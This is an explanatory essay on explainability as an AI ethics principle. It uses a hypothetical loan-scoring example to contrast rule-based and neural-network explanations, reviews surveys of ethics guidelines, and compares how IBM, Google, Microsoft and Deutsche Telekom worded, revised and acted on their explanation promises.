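# Explainability as an ethical principle in company AI policies, and its limits for large neural networks

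## What it means to explain a model's conclusion

An AI system is explainable when someone can account for its particular conclusions to a given person, in terms that person can use. For example, an applicant may want to know why a lender's software gave their loan application a certain score, or a patient may want to know why a hospital's software flagged their scan. As an ethical principle, explainability means that AI systems should be explainable in this sense. Many statements of AI ethics include the principle, including those that companies publish about their own products. Software that follows a short list of written rules can meet it easily. Large neural networks, the technology behind current chatbots, are much harder to explain because no one wrote the rules by which they turn a question into an answer.

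### Neural networks and their parameters

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that represent the input, such as the pixels of an image, the entries on a form, or the words of a question. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers (the network's parameters), adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing any negative sum with zero, and passes the results on. The last layer gives the output.

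Training sets the values of a network's parameters. Engineers start with random values, run an example with a known answer through the network, and measure how far the output is from that answer. A procedure then calculates whether raising each parameter slightly would increase or reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces it. The engineers repeat this with many examples until the outputs are mostly right.

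No engineer picks the final parameter values, and no single parameter stands for "debt" or "risk" the way a spreadsheet cell might. What one parameter contributes depends on the values of the others. Its position within a layer has no meaning either, because an engineer can reorder the layer's units, moving their parameters with them, and the network will give the same outputs. Ten units allow more than 3.6 million such orderings.

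A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters. Its developers train it first to predict the next piece of text, and then to follow instructions. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that how such a model arrives at its next word is not generally understandable to people. A developer could print every multiplication in the calculation, but a person reading out 70 billion parameters at one a second, without sleep, would need about 2,200 years and would have only a list of numbers.

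### A loan refusal, scored two ways

An imaginary lender approves any application that scores 45 or more. Its clerks use a points card that starts every applicant at 50, adds 10 points for a new job and subtracts 20 for high debt. An applicant with a new job and high debt scores 50 + 10 − 20 = 40, so the lender refuses the loan. The card fully explains that score. Anyone can check the arithmetic and see that the same applicant would have scored 60 without the debt.

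Real lenders use a similar method. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noted that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression is a statistical method that adds up weighted facts, much as the card does.

Suppose the lender now replaces the card with a neural network and trains it on the records of past loans.

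| Applicant | Points card | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 50 | 50 |
| New job only | 60 | 60 |
| High debt only | 30 | 30 |
| New job and high debt | 40 | 20 |

The lender still refuses the applicant who has both a new job and high debt, but the score is now 20 instead of 40. In the network, a new job adds 10 points for someone without high debt and subtracts 10 points for someone with it, and nobody wrote down why. The score of 20 is consistent with two explanations. Past borrowers in that position may often have missed payments because their income was unsettled, or the records may have held only a few such borrowers, who happened to miss payments.

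With two yes-or-no facts, the lender can at least print all four scores. Thirty facts would give more than a billion combinations, and an application written in free text has no fixed set of combinations to list.

The card completely explains the score of 40, but not why the lender believes high debt deserves a deduction of 20. Such weights can be fragile. In Lipton's example, a simple additive model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy and weak immunity. A lender can therefore explain a conclusion perfectly even if the rule behind it is bad.

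### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Writers often use transparency, interpretability and explainability interchangeably. Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system: that it is an AI system, what data went into it, what its purpose is, how it did in tests and where its limits lie. The lender could publish all of that and the applicant would still not know where the 20 came from. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. The card is very easy to follow, while the network is hard to follow. Explainability concerns one conclusion and one listener, so it can vary between listeners even when the model stays the same.

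Published definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" disagree. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies from a publicly funded German project, uses "interpretability" for models that people can understand from their structure. It uses "explainability" for methods that make a model's behaviour, or one of its decisions, understandable for some purpose. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now under revision, nearly reverses these meanings. There, explainability concerns the mechanism, or "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why", meaning what the output signifies for the person using it. Transparency covers "what happened". An earlier NIST report (2021) made a similar distinction, based on experimental psychology, and added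 that people often want the mechanism in order to improve the algorithm. A company that promises "explainable AI" may therefore mean that it will describe the mechanism to its engineers or that it will give its customers a reason.

Lipton found that researchers also used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without saying which. One is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step in a reasonable time. Another is decomposability, where each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. A third concerns the training procedure, for instance whether mathematicians can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

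A model can have one of these properties without the other. A network that scores just two facts might have a dozen parameters, and a person could calculate its output by hand without knowing what any of them stood for. That network would be simulatable but not decomposable. A points card with 50,000 lines would be decomposable but too long to simulate. Lipton concluded that additive models, rule lists and decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) are not inherently interpretable, because any of them can become too large for a person to follow.

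### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input, while a global explanation accounts for its behavior over all inputs. The two are nearly the same for the scorecard, because a new job adds 10 points for every applicant. In the network, the effect of a new job also depends on debt, so a lender who explained one approval with "a new job adds 10 points" would mislead a later applicant who was in debt. Lipton similarly warns that a map of the image regions that mattered most to a model's output may look very different after a single pixel changes.

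Explanations also differ in when they are produced. The card has its explanation built in, whereas for a network someone usually has to produce a post hoc explanation, in a separate step after the output exists. Lipton pointed out that human explanations may also be post hoc, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. Post hoc methods let a company keep an accurate but opaque model, which is much of their appeal, but the explanations they produce may have nothing to do with the original calculation.

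That doubt is why researchers distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers routinely confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give the judge.

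People asked whether an explanation seems good can judge only its plausibility, because if they could tell what the model had really done, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by people who see the explanation do not show that it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, but they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the system had reached its answers.

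Plausible explanations also suit a company that has something to defend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several uses of explanations, including teaching, checking another person's understanding, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. It treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and calls pursuing it in AI explanations an ethical issue.

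Perfect faithfulness is probably too much to ask. Any explanation shorter than the model's calculation leaves something out, so on some input it will go wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, and to say when a method is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs. This seems right, but it requires whoever offers an explanation to know how faithful it is in the case at hand.

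### Where opacity comes from, and who is asking

Opacity is the lack of access to, or understanding of, how a model reaches its outputs. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, by Facchini and Termine, reports Jenna Burrell's typology of three sources of opacity and matches them with causes. The simplest source is secrecy, as when the lender has the points card and will not show it. The second is lack of technical training, as when the lender publishes the formula and the applicant cannot read it. The third is scale, when the model is too large and intricate for even a trained person with access to follow. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a patient expert can make up for a lack of training, but neither helps much with scale. For a large neural network, promising openness is therefore different from promising an explanation.

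Facchini and Termine go further and argue that opacity depends on who is asking and why. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a simple decision tree just as opaque as a neural network, since neither explains the biological mechanism. In the loan example, too, whether the model is opaque depends on who wants the explanation and what they need it for.

The refused applicant is the affected person, the one the system has drawn a conclusion about. She needs to know which facts about her counted, whether they are correct, and what she could change. Legal rights to an explanation mostly concern people in her position. The lender's employee must decide, perhaps within minutes, whether to rely on the score in this case or overrule it. Learning that the network was trained on few applicants like this one may help him more than learning anything about how it works. *Four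 Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), therefore calls for systems to flag cases that lie outside their design or in which their answers are unreliable.

An auditor cares less about any single refusal than about a global account of the model's decisions, for example whether the penalty for having both a new job and debt falls mainly on one ethnic group. She cannot learn this from accuracy figures. The engineer wants to understand the mechanism in enough technical detail to repair it.

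Different audiences need different explanations. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and her parents. They list two separate principles, that an explanation should be understandable to its intended audience and that it should accurately reflect the system's process, and observe that the two are in tension. A full account may be useless to most listeners, and shortening it leaves out part of what happened.

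### Three tests of a meaningful explanation

An explanation of the refusal is useful to the person who receives it if it is faithful to how the model reached the decision, lets them predict what the model would do if the input changed, and lets them spot or contest an error.

The prediction test resembles what Jacovi and Goldberg call forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and try to say what the model's output was. This is useful, but a sloppy explanation can pass the test by giving the answer away. Asking about a changed input is more demanding, because people must have learned something about how the output depends on the facts.

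Lipton writes that to contest a decision, people need an explanation with clear reasoning based on claims that can be shown to be false, and a way to get the decision changed if they are. He also cites a case that shows the value of spotting errors, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The pattern in the data was real, but only because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have put them in danger. If a doctor were told that the model rated a patient's risk as lower because of asthma, that explanation would be faithful to the model and would give the doctor an excellent reason to object.

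Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "Your debt was too high, although your new job counted in your favour." This explanation passes every test if the score came from the card. If the score came from the network, the explanation is just as convincing, but the part about her job is false. She would predict a lower score with the same debt and an older job, when her score would have risen from 20 to 30. She could still dispute the debt figure, so even a partly false explanation has some use.

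A printout of all the network's parameters has the opposite problem, because it is completely faithful but she can't use it to predict or contest anything.

The lender might do better to give her the scores themselves, which are 20 with the new job and the debt, 30 with the debt alone, and 60 with the job alone. These scores describe the network accurately, and they let her predict what these changes would do and check whether the lender has her facts right. But she cannot judge whether a new job should lower an indebted applicant's score by 10 points, because nobody at the lender knows whether that penalty reflects a real risk or a few unlucky borrowers in the old records.

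## Why explainability is cited so often

Most published lists of AI ethics principles include explainability, usually under the same heading as transparency. Several groups of researchers have collected such lists and counted the principles in them. In one of the first counts, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched the web until April 2019, followed up references, and collected 84 documents from companies, governments, universities and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents and fairness in 68, and no principle appeared in all 84.

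Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) reviewed 200 documents in six languages for *Worldwide AI Ethics*. Ten researchers each read a share, and then one team member reclassified all 200 so that the same person's judgement applied throughout. The group of principles containing transparency and explainability was the most common, appearing in 82.5% of the documents in the version published in 2023.

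Corrêa and colleagues also summarise two smaller counts in which transparency did not come first. Fjeld and colleagues (2020) sorted the principles in 36 documents into eight themes. Fairness appeared in all the documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each, and transparency and explainability, counted as one theme, in 94%. Hagendorff chose 21 documents he considered relevant to the international debate and left out most company policies. He found transparency in 68% of them, and accountability, privacy and justice in 77% each.

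| Count | Documents | Terms counted together | Share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure, showing | 87% | 1st |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Transparency and explainability, as a theme with narrower principles inside it | 94% | 4th |
| Hagendorff | 21 | Transparency | 68% | 4th |
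| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Transparency, explainability, auditability | 82.5% | 1st |

### What the counts measure

These percentages don't measure how many documents call for explanations of particular conclusions. In the 2019 count, a document that promised only to disclose how a company used data got the same mark as one that promised a reason for every decision. Corrêa and colleagues at first listed auditability separately from transparency and explainability, but merged them after the first reading because the values seemed close. Merging categories can raise a count but can't lower it. For example, a policy that promised to let an outside auditor inspect the imaginary lender's neural network would count toward the merged principle, even if the lender told applicants nothing.

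A more recent study, *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), counted transparency and explainability separately in 54 declarations from 2017 to 2025, 45 of them national and nine from international bodies such as the OECD, the G7 and the EU. One researcher recorded the principles listed in the relevant section of each declaration. Transparency appeared in all the European declarations, 75% of the Asian ones and more than 75% of the African ones. Explainability appeared in half of the African declarations and 13% of those from the Americas.

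These regional figures need care because the 45 national declarations are spread over four regions, so a few documents can change a percentage substantially, and because the study selected countries for their prominence in earlier comparisons. The study also gives no overall share for explainability. Its abstract reports 75% for transparency, but this appears to mean that the principle exceeded 50% in three of the four regions, so it is not comparable with the 82.5% above. Still, the gap between the two terms is large enough to show that "most cited" describes the group rather than explainability alone, which may be much less common.

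The counts also include some of the same documents, which partly explains any agreement between them. At least six of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues discuss by title, including IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* and the Toronto Declaration, were among the 84 from 2019.

The overall ranking is a poor guide to company policies. Companies wrote about a quarter of the 200 documents, and Corrêa and colleagues found that the principle they included most often was reliability (87.5%). Governments most often included transparency (89.5%), and civil society organisations fairness (88.2%). The companies' figure for transparency could still be high, though below 87.5%. By contrast, according to *Ethics Without Teeth?*, Schiff and colleagues examined 112 documents and found that the private sector often prioritised technical problems such as algorithmic bias and transparency,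 while the public sector focused on unemployment and economic growth. The findings may conflict because one study counted mentions and the other judged emphasis. A count restricted to companies, such as Paul de Laat's, is more relevant than either.

### The rise of 2018

Corrêa and colleagues found that transparency was outside the ten most cited principles in documents from 2014, when fairness, reliability and dignity were cited most. Accountability was the main concern in 2017. Transparency became the most cited principle in 2018 and was still first when the study ended.

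The later part of this trend is better supported than the earlier part. Of the 200 documents, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018, and 27 have no date. That leaves only 44 for all other years, so the ranking for 2014 must rest on a small number of documents.

Any explanation of the principle's popularity has to fit these dates. Four are common: the argument that the other principles depend on explainability, public disputes over opaque scoring, adoption by international bodies, and imitation. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

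### A fifth principle for medical ethics

Medical ethics has long used four principles: doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence), respecting people's autonomy, and justice. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) proposed that AI ethics adopt these four and add a fifth, explicability. They used the word to cover both intelligibility (how does a system work?) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?).

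They argued that the other four principles depend on explainability. People can only tell whether a system does good or harm if they understand what it is doing. They can only decide sensibly whether to hand it a decision if they know how it would act in their place. And if the system treats someone unjustly, somebody has to be answerable for it and able to find out why.

The loan example shows why explainability is appealing. The lender can promise justice, but nobody can check that it has kept the promise without knowing whether the network's penalty for a new job combined with high debt reflects a real risk.

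However, the need to check whether a system follows the other principles supports disclosing data about its results at least as strongly as it supports explaining each conclusion. If the lender had enough indebted borrowers in both new and old jobs, it could test the penalty by comparing how often each group repaid. An auditor could compare refusal rates between ethnic groups. Both checks can be done with data about the system's results, without knowing how the network reached a score of 20.

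There is good evidence that the proposal influenced at least one important document. In April 2019, the expert group that the European Commission appointed to write its ethics guidelines made explicability one of its four principles. The word was unusual, and Floridi and several of his co-authors sat on the group. But transparency rose to first place in 2018, and *AI4People* did not come out until 26 November of that year. The proposal can have had little to do with that rise, although it gave later authors a reason to keep the principle.

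Jobin, Ienca and Vayena offered a more general version of the same explanation, suggesting that transparency may be so common partly because it enables other ethical practices. An author concerned mainly with privacy and one concerned mainly with discrimination would then both have a use for it. This is plausible, and it fits the 84 documents they reviewed, whose authors recommended transparency for reducing harm, for legal purposes, for gaining trust and for democratic participation. It does not explain why the principle became more common when it did.

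### Disputes over opaque scores

Public controversy fits the timing better. In 2016 Angwin and colleagues published an investigation of COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They found that Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a popular book about harmful scoring systems, came out the same year. Corrêa and colleagues list both among the events that may have drawn attention to AI ethics, along with two from 2018: the first death caused by a self-driving Uber car, and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a firm used personal data without consent to target political advertising.

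They offer this as a hypothesis. These events explain why so many organisations wrote ethics documents in 2018, but not why those documents would cite transparency more often than fairness, safety or privacy. The complaint about COMPAS concerned unequal error rates, which the investigators could calculate from scores and later arrests without knowing how the software worked. The Uber death concerned safety, and Cambridge Analytica concerned privacy. Documents that cite an opaque score as their reason for including the principle would be better evidence, but the counts did not record each document's reasons.

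Corrêa and colleagues also suggest that organisations may prefer to show concern about problems they have some idea how to solve. Researchers had worked on interpretability for longer than on most of the other problems and had some techniques to offer, whereas organisations have almost no idea how to address, for example, the effect of AI on labour rights. The 2019 count partly fits this explanation, because technical solutions for transparency came mostly from the private sector. However, only 9% of the documents in Hagendorff's sample proposed any technical way of carrying out their principles, so if their authors chose principles because they had methods for them, few described those methods.

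### Official adoption and imitation

Three international texts gave the principle official standing, and they word it differently. In its guidelines, the EU expert group asked for open processes, clear communication of a system's capabilities and purpose, and decisions that are explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. It accepted that a reason for a particular output is not always available, and said that other measures might then be necessary, such as records for tracing what happened, audits, and honest communication about the system's capabilities.

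The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under its principle of transparency and explainability, organisations should provide meaningful information that suits the context and the state of the art. Affected people should be able to understand an output and challenge it if it harms them. The 2024 revision limited the request for plain information about the factors or logic behind an output to cases where providing it is feasible and useful.

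UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, followed with a recommendation in November 2021. It defines explainability as making an AI system's outcome intelligible, which includes understanding how each algorithmic building block works and contributes to the result. Taken literally, this is far more demanding than the other two definitions. The lender might satisfy the EU group with an audit and a clear statement of the network's limits, but under the UNESCO definition it would need to know what the parts of the network do.

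All three came after the rise of 2018, so they could not have started it, though they may have helped sustain it. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* describes governments mainly leading the writing of principles before 2019, and companies receiving recommendations after 2020 to apply them. The 2019 count does not fit this very well, because many companies had already written their own principles by that spring. It included 19 documents from companies and 18 from government agencies.

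Researchers outside Europe also cite the EU expert group's guidelines. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* surveyed Chinese academic papers and found 110 that referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 40 referred to the EU guidelines and 21 to the Chinese government's governance principles. But 37 referred to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from his science fiction, so a reference to a guideline is weak evidence that anyone has adopted it.

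Guidelines may cite explainability partly because they copy one another, but this is hard to prove. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 17 of their 84 documents by following references in others, which shows that guideline writers often read one another's work. *Ethics Without Teeth?* reports that the principles in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mirrored those of the OECD. The clearest case is "explicability", a term the European guidelines took from Floridi's group. For most documents, though, similar wording could equally come from people who faced the same problem and chose the same familiar word. Telling these apart would require comparing texts and dates line by line, which none of the counts involved.

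*Ethics Without Teeth?* explains how such norms spread using a theory from a scholar named Winston. In this theory, a norm is a loose cluster of problems, values and behaviours, and each new adopter may combine them differently as long as the community regards the result as close enough. We would therefore expect adopters to use the same words with different meanings. The theory describes the documents well, but it would fit almost any mixture of agreement and disagreement, so the counts cannot confirm it.

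### Frequency and importance

These counts can't show whether explainability is among the most important principles. Researchers mark each principle as present or absent, so a single sentence counts as much as a chapter, and the documents range from fewer than 500 words to more than 266 pages. The counts also don't adjust for several documents coming from the same source. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, 58 come from the United States. IBM has five and Microsoft has four, so a habit at one company can be counted several times.

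Ranking the principles by importance gives a different order from ranking them by how often they are cited. *Ethics Without Teeth?* summarises a study in which Rothenberger and colleagues asked experts to rate ethical guidelines by importance. Responsibility came first with an average of 4.51, followed by data privacy with 4.4 and transparency with 4.28. The differences are small and the ratings come from one set of interviews, but the experts were at least rating importance itself. Nor does rare mention show that a principle is unimportant. Only 14 of the 84 documents from 2019 mentioned sustainability and six mentioned solidarity, which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena treated as a gap in the debate.

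An organisation also shows how important a principle is to it by what it gives up when two principles conflict. For example, explaining a model in detail may expose its weaknesses to attackers, which puts transparency in conflict with security. A company that lists both is counted under each, but the count doesn't show which one it would give up.

The more serious difficulty is that authors who use the same word may be promising different things. Corrêa and colleagues compare several definitions from their sample. *ARCC*, a framework from the Chinese company Tencent, calls for explanations of decisions "when appropriate", for audits, and for telling users about a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. A guide from the accounting firm PwC says people should be able to see the reasoning behind each decision, with explanations fitted to regulators, data scientists, business sponsors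 and consumers, but its definition does not mention audits or a right to an explanation. Tieto, a Finnish software company, wrote that its systems can be explained and can explain themselves.

The refused applicant would get something different under each policy. A lender that followed Tencent's wording could describe the network's purpose and limits and decide that an explanation of her refusal was not appropriate. A lender that followed PwC's would owe her and the regulator separate explanations of the score of 20. One that followed Tieto's might have the software write her a reason, whether or not it was true. All three lenders could say that their AI was explainable, and a count of policies that cite explainability would include all three.

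The 2019 count found similar differences over what organisations should disclose. Some authors asked for the source code, and others for the system's limitations, its use of data, the name of whoever is responsible, or the amount invested. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. This difference matters because an audit lets an outsider check the system, whereas a technical tool may remain under the control of the company that built the system.

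Larsson (2022), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, treats explainability as only one of four parts of transparency. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* also calls it a subset of transparency, and adds that other measures can matter more, such as telling people who is accountable for a decision and how to get in touch about it. Someone whose application has been refused, for example, could well find a name and telephone number more useful than a poor explanation.

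Some researchers have moved from counting terms in guidelines to examining how the guidelines explain them. *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024) compares how much detail and how many examples guidelines from ten leading AI countries and from bodies such as the EU give for each term. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) uses informed consent in medicine as its model for turning a general value into specific commitments. The comparison with medical ethics is fair because a hospital that endorses autonomy must still decide what a doctor has to tell a patient before an operation.

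Broad agreement on a word has some value. Seger, whom Corrêa and colleagues cite, argues that principles are a useful starting point for discussing regulation because they bring a society's own context into rulemaking. A loan applicant can also hold a lender to account more easily if it has published a promise. But she first has to know whether the lender promised to explain her score, publish facts about the system, or let an auditor examine it.

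## What company policies promise

Company AI policies make promises about explanation that fall into roughly four levels of strength. The strongest is a promise to explain each conclusion. The next is to offer explanations where they are relevant, and the third is to make systems understandable in general. The weakest is to disclose facts about the system. One policy may contain several of these promises.

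### Explaining each conclusion

IBM has made the strongest promise, one that would sometimes require a company to give up a product. IBM's *Explainability*, a page of guidance for design teams, quotes an earlier company statement that businesses must be able to explain what went into their algorithms' recommendations, and that if they can't, their systems "shouldn't be on the market".

How strict the rule is depends on what "went into" means. The imaginary lender could truthfully say that the applicant's job and debt went into her score, whether it used the points card or the neural network. But that would not tell her why the network gave her 20. IBM's statement also says that people should understand how a system came to a given conclusion, which suggests IBM meant more than a list of inputs.

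An older list of AI "pillars" from IBM is clearer. In it, IBM says that any system on the market whose recommendations could significantly affect individuals should be able to explain how and why it reached a particular conclusion. A loan refusal would surely count as a significant effect, and IBM makes no exception for large neural networks.

Under IBM's design guidance, teams should let users ask at any time why a system is doing what it is doing. In IBM's example, hotel guests can ask a room assistant why it recommended a place to visit and which data it used. But IBM accepts that users may not always have access to the full decision process, as with financial investment algorithms. It also asks teams whether they need to hide anything for security or intellectual property reasons. A lender could easily argue that its scoring model falls under the same exceptions.

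A separate IBM statement of principles is headed "New technology must be transparent and explainable", but most of the specific commitments under that heading concern disclosure. IBM promises to make clear when and why it uses AI, where the main data came from and how it trained the system. Its only commitment about the system's conclusions is to support policies that will ensure people understand them.

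### Weaker promises

Google's 2018 principles, reprinted in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023*, promised systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". The principle leaves open who decides which explanations are relevant. The mention of appeal is valuable, though, because, as Lipton argued, people contesting a decision need a way to get it changed as well as an explanation.

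Microsoft (2024) gives its product teams much more detailed instructions. The second version of its Responsible AI Standard came out in June 2022, although AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, dates it to June 2024. It has three transparency goals, which cover different systems:

- Goal T1, on intelligibility, covers systems whose outputs Microsoft intends to inform decisions by or about people.
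- Goal T2, on communication, covers every AI system. Teams must publish documentation of what the system can do, what it is for, where its limits lie and how accurate it is.
- Goal T3, on disclosure, covers systems that imitate human interaction, unless it is obvious that they are AI, and systems that produce images, audio or video that could falsely appear authentic.

Under T1, the team must identify the people who will make decisions using the system and the people those decisions will be about. It must design the system so that both groups can understand its intended uses, interpret its behaviour well enough for an informed decision, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs. Before release, the team must test whether both groups can interpret the system's responses reasonably well.

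A loan-scoring model would fall under T1 and T2. A general chatbot would fall under T2, and also under T3 if people might mistake it for a human. It would fall under T1 only if Microsoft intended its answers to inform decisions about or by people, though users may rely on it for decisions that Microsoft did not intend it to inform.

T1 requires a test that includes the people affected, which makes it easier to check than IBM's broader promise. It does not require a reason for each output, so a team might satisfy it by teaching people how to read a score and when to doubt it. If the system fails the test, the team must agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage the gap until it can close it. T1 is less strict than IBM's rule about the market because it does not itself forbid release.

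Microsoft's public wording is more general. The company's *Principles and approach* states that "AI systems should be understandable" and follows this with a question about how to ensure that people correctly understand what a system can do. That question is more about transparency than about explaining individual conclusions.

In its *AI Guidelines* of April 2018, the German telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom said that it takes great care in the initial algorithm of its own AI solutions to prevent "Black Boxes". The company can keep this promise to take care even if some of its systems turn out to be opaque. The promise also covers only the company's own solutions, and a company that buys a model may have no access to its workings. The guideline adds that the company's AI solutions are transparent, auditable and fully documented, so it might be more useful to an auditor than to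 a customer.

The differences are easier to see if the lender adopts each wording in turn.

| Promise | Example | What the refused applicant could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Explain each conclusion | IBM's older pillars | How and why the network reached a score of 20 |
| Offer relevant explanations | Google's 2018 principles | An explanation the lender considers relevant, and an appeal |
| Make systems understandable | Microsoft's goal T1 | Enough help to interpret a score of 20 |
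| Disclose facts about the system | Microsoft's goal T2 | Published notes on the network's purpose, limits and accuracy |

The documentation under T2 is mainly for organisations that are building on a system or deciding whether to use it. The applicant could read it, but she isn't its intended reader.

### How the wording has changed

Google's AI principles no longer promise explanations. The promise was still there at the end of 2023, when Google also listed "simple, helpful explanations" among its three essential practices for generative AI. Google revised the principles in 2025, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The current text, *AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google still commits to human oversight and feedback mechanisms, but the text does not mention explanations or appeal. The word "transparency",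 which the 2018 version used in connection with data, is also absent.

Google said that the revision reflected its latest understanding of the opportunities and risks of AI. That is a general reason for revising the principles, but it does not explain why Google dropped this promise. The omission does not show that Google's products have stopped giving explanations. Google still publishes model cards, short documents about how it made a model, how the model works and what it is for. Its published commitments have moved from the second row of the table to the fourth.

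IBM's change is less clear-cut. Its older list had five pillars, with explainability and transparency as separate entries. Its newer list has four and puts explanations under transparency, where IBM says systems should be designed to provide "explanations and sufficient observability". IBM does not define observability there, but software engineers generally use the word for the ability to tell what a running system is doing from its logs and measurements. That could be very useful to an engineer even if it didn't help a loan applicant.

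The new wording is broader in that it covers AI systems in general, not only those with significant effects on individuals. But it no longer says that a system should explain how and why it arrived at a particular conclusion, so a general description of how the model works might now be enough. IBM's examples of its open-source tools include its fairness and robustness toolkits but no longer include AI Explainability 360. Since these are only examples, the omission does not mean that IBM has withdrawn the toolkit.

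None of these pages is dated, so it is hard to say when IBM made the change. A customer who found both versions would have to ask which one IBM considers binding.

Deutsche Telekom has kept its 2018 guidelines, and one of its managers, writing for the group's IT services company T-Systems, says they remain exemplary (Wisselink, 2025, *More than technology*). Wisselink also writes that many AI models are complex "black boxes" and that explaining deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) is still a challenge. One of the guidelines originally mentioned black boxes, but his summary of it refers only to reviewing the data that goes into the company's AI.

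These statements are compatible, since Wisselink is describing AI models in general and the company promises only to take care in its guideline. He also reports that every AI system at Deutsche Telekom must go through a standard ethics assessment, which gives the company a chance to notice an opaque model before using it. But a reader of the 2018 guidelines could reasonably have expected the company to avoid such models.

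### What companies did about their promises

In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, de Laat (2021) examined whether 24 companies with the expertise to build their own AI acted on their principles. Of these, 19 had published principles. He included the other five, among them Amazon, Apple and Facebook (now Meta), because they belonged to the Partnership on AI, whose members declare that they will "endeavor to uphold" its tenets. He searched only in English and left out Chinese companies, so his results mostly describe large American and European firms.

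Transparency or explainability appeared in the principles of 18 of the 19 companies. Only fairness appeared more often, in all 19. The larger counts left open whether companies cite transparency or explainability as often as governments do, and this count seems to settle the question, at least for companies that develop AI themselves.

De Laat's list shows that the 18 companies worded their commitments differently. Eleven named explainability, alone or with transparency. Google promised relevant explanations, Microsoft intelligibility and Deutsche Telekom no black boxes. The other four (SAP, Philips, Unity Technologies and DeepMind) named only transparency. De Laat warned that the terms leave room for interpretation. "Explainability" might mean describing how a model produces predictions, saying which facts mattered in one case, or saying what would have changed the result.

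The tenets of the Partnership on AI also include explainability, so Facebook and OpenAI, as members, had committed to trying to uphold it. De Laat excluded OpenAI because it had only recently started selling products. This commitment is much weaker than a promise to explain a particular answer to a user.

De Laat then searched for evidence that the companies had put their principles into practice. Seven of the 24 had published nothing about doing so, and 14 had taken no visible steps to change how they governed AI. Half had produced neither training materials nor software tools. He counted eight with tools of some kind, and at least seven of those had one for explainability.

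Companies with stronger wording did not necessarily do more. Samsung, Sony and Kakao, the South Korean internet company, all named explainability, and Deutsche Telekom promised to prevent black boxes, but all four were among the seven companies for which de Laat found no evidence of action. SAP, the German business software company, and DeepMind named only transparency, yet they were two of the three companies with both an internal ethics committee and a panel of outside advisers. SAP also published its advisers' names. The study relied on what companies made public, so the seven may have done more than it shows.

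### The toolkits

Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the others. Each had released free software for explaining models, and de Laat describes what the programs did at the time.

Google's What-If Tool lets an engineer pick a case, change its details and see how the output changes. It can also find the most similar case that received a different result. For the refused applicant, that would be someone who also has a new job but doesn't have high debt. That person scores 60 and gets the loan. An applicant with high debt and an older job also differs from her in one fact, but scores only 30.

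IBM's AI Explainability 360 offers a wider choice of methods. Some build a model from simple rules, so it needs no later explanation. Others explain a finished model. One finds similar past cases, and another looks for the smallest set of facts that would lead to a favourable result. A more experimental method trains a model on explanations as well as answers, so that it learns to produce both.

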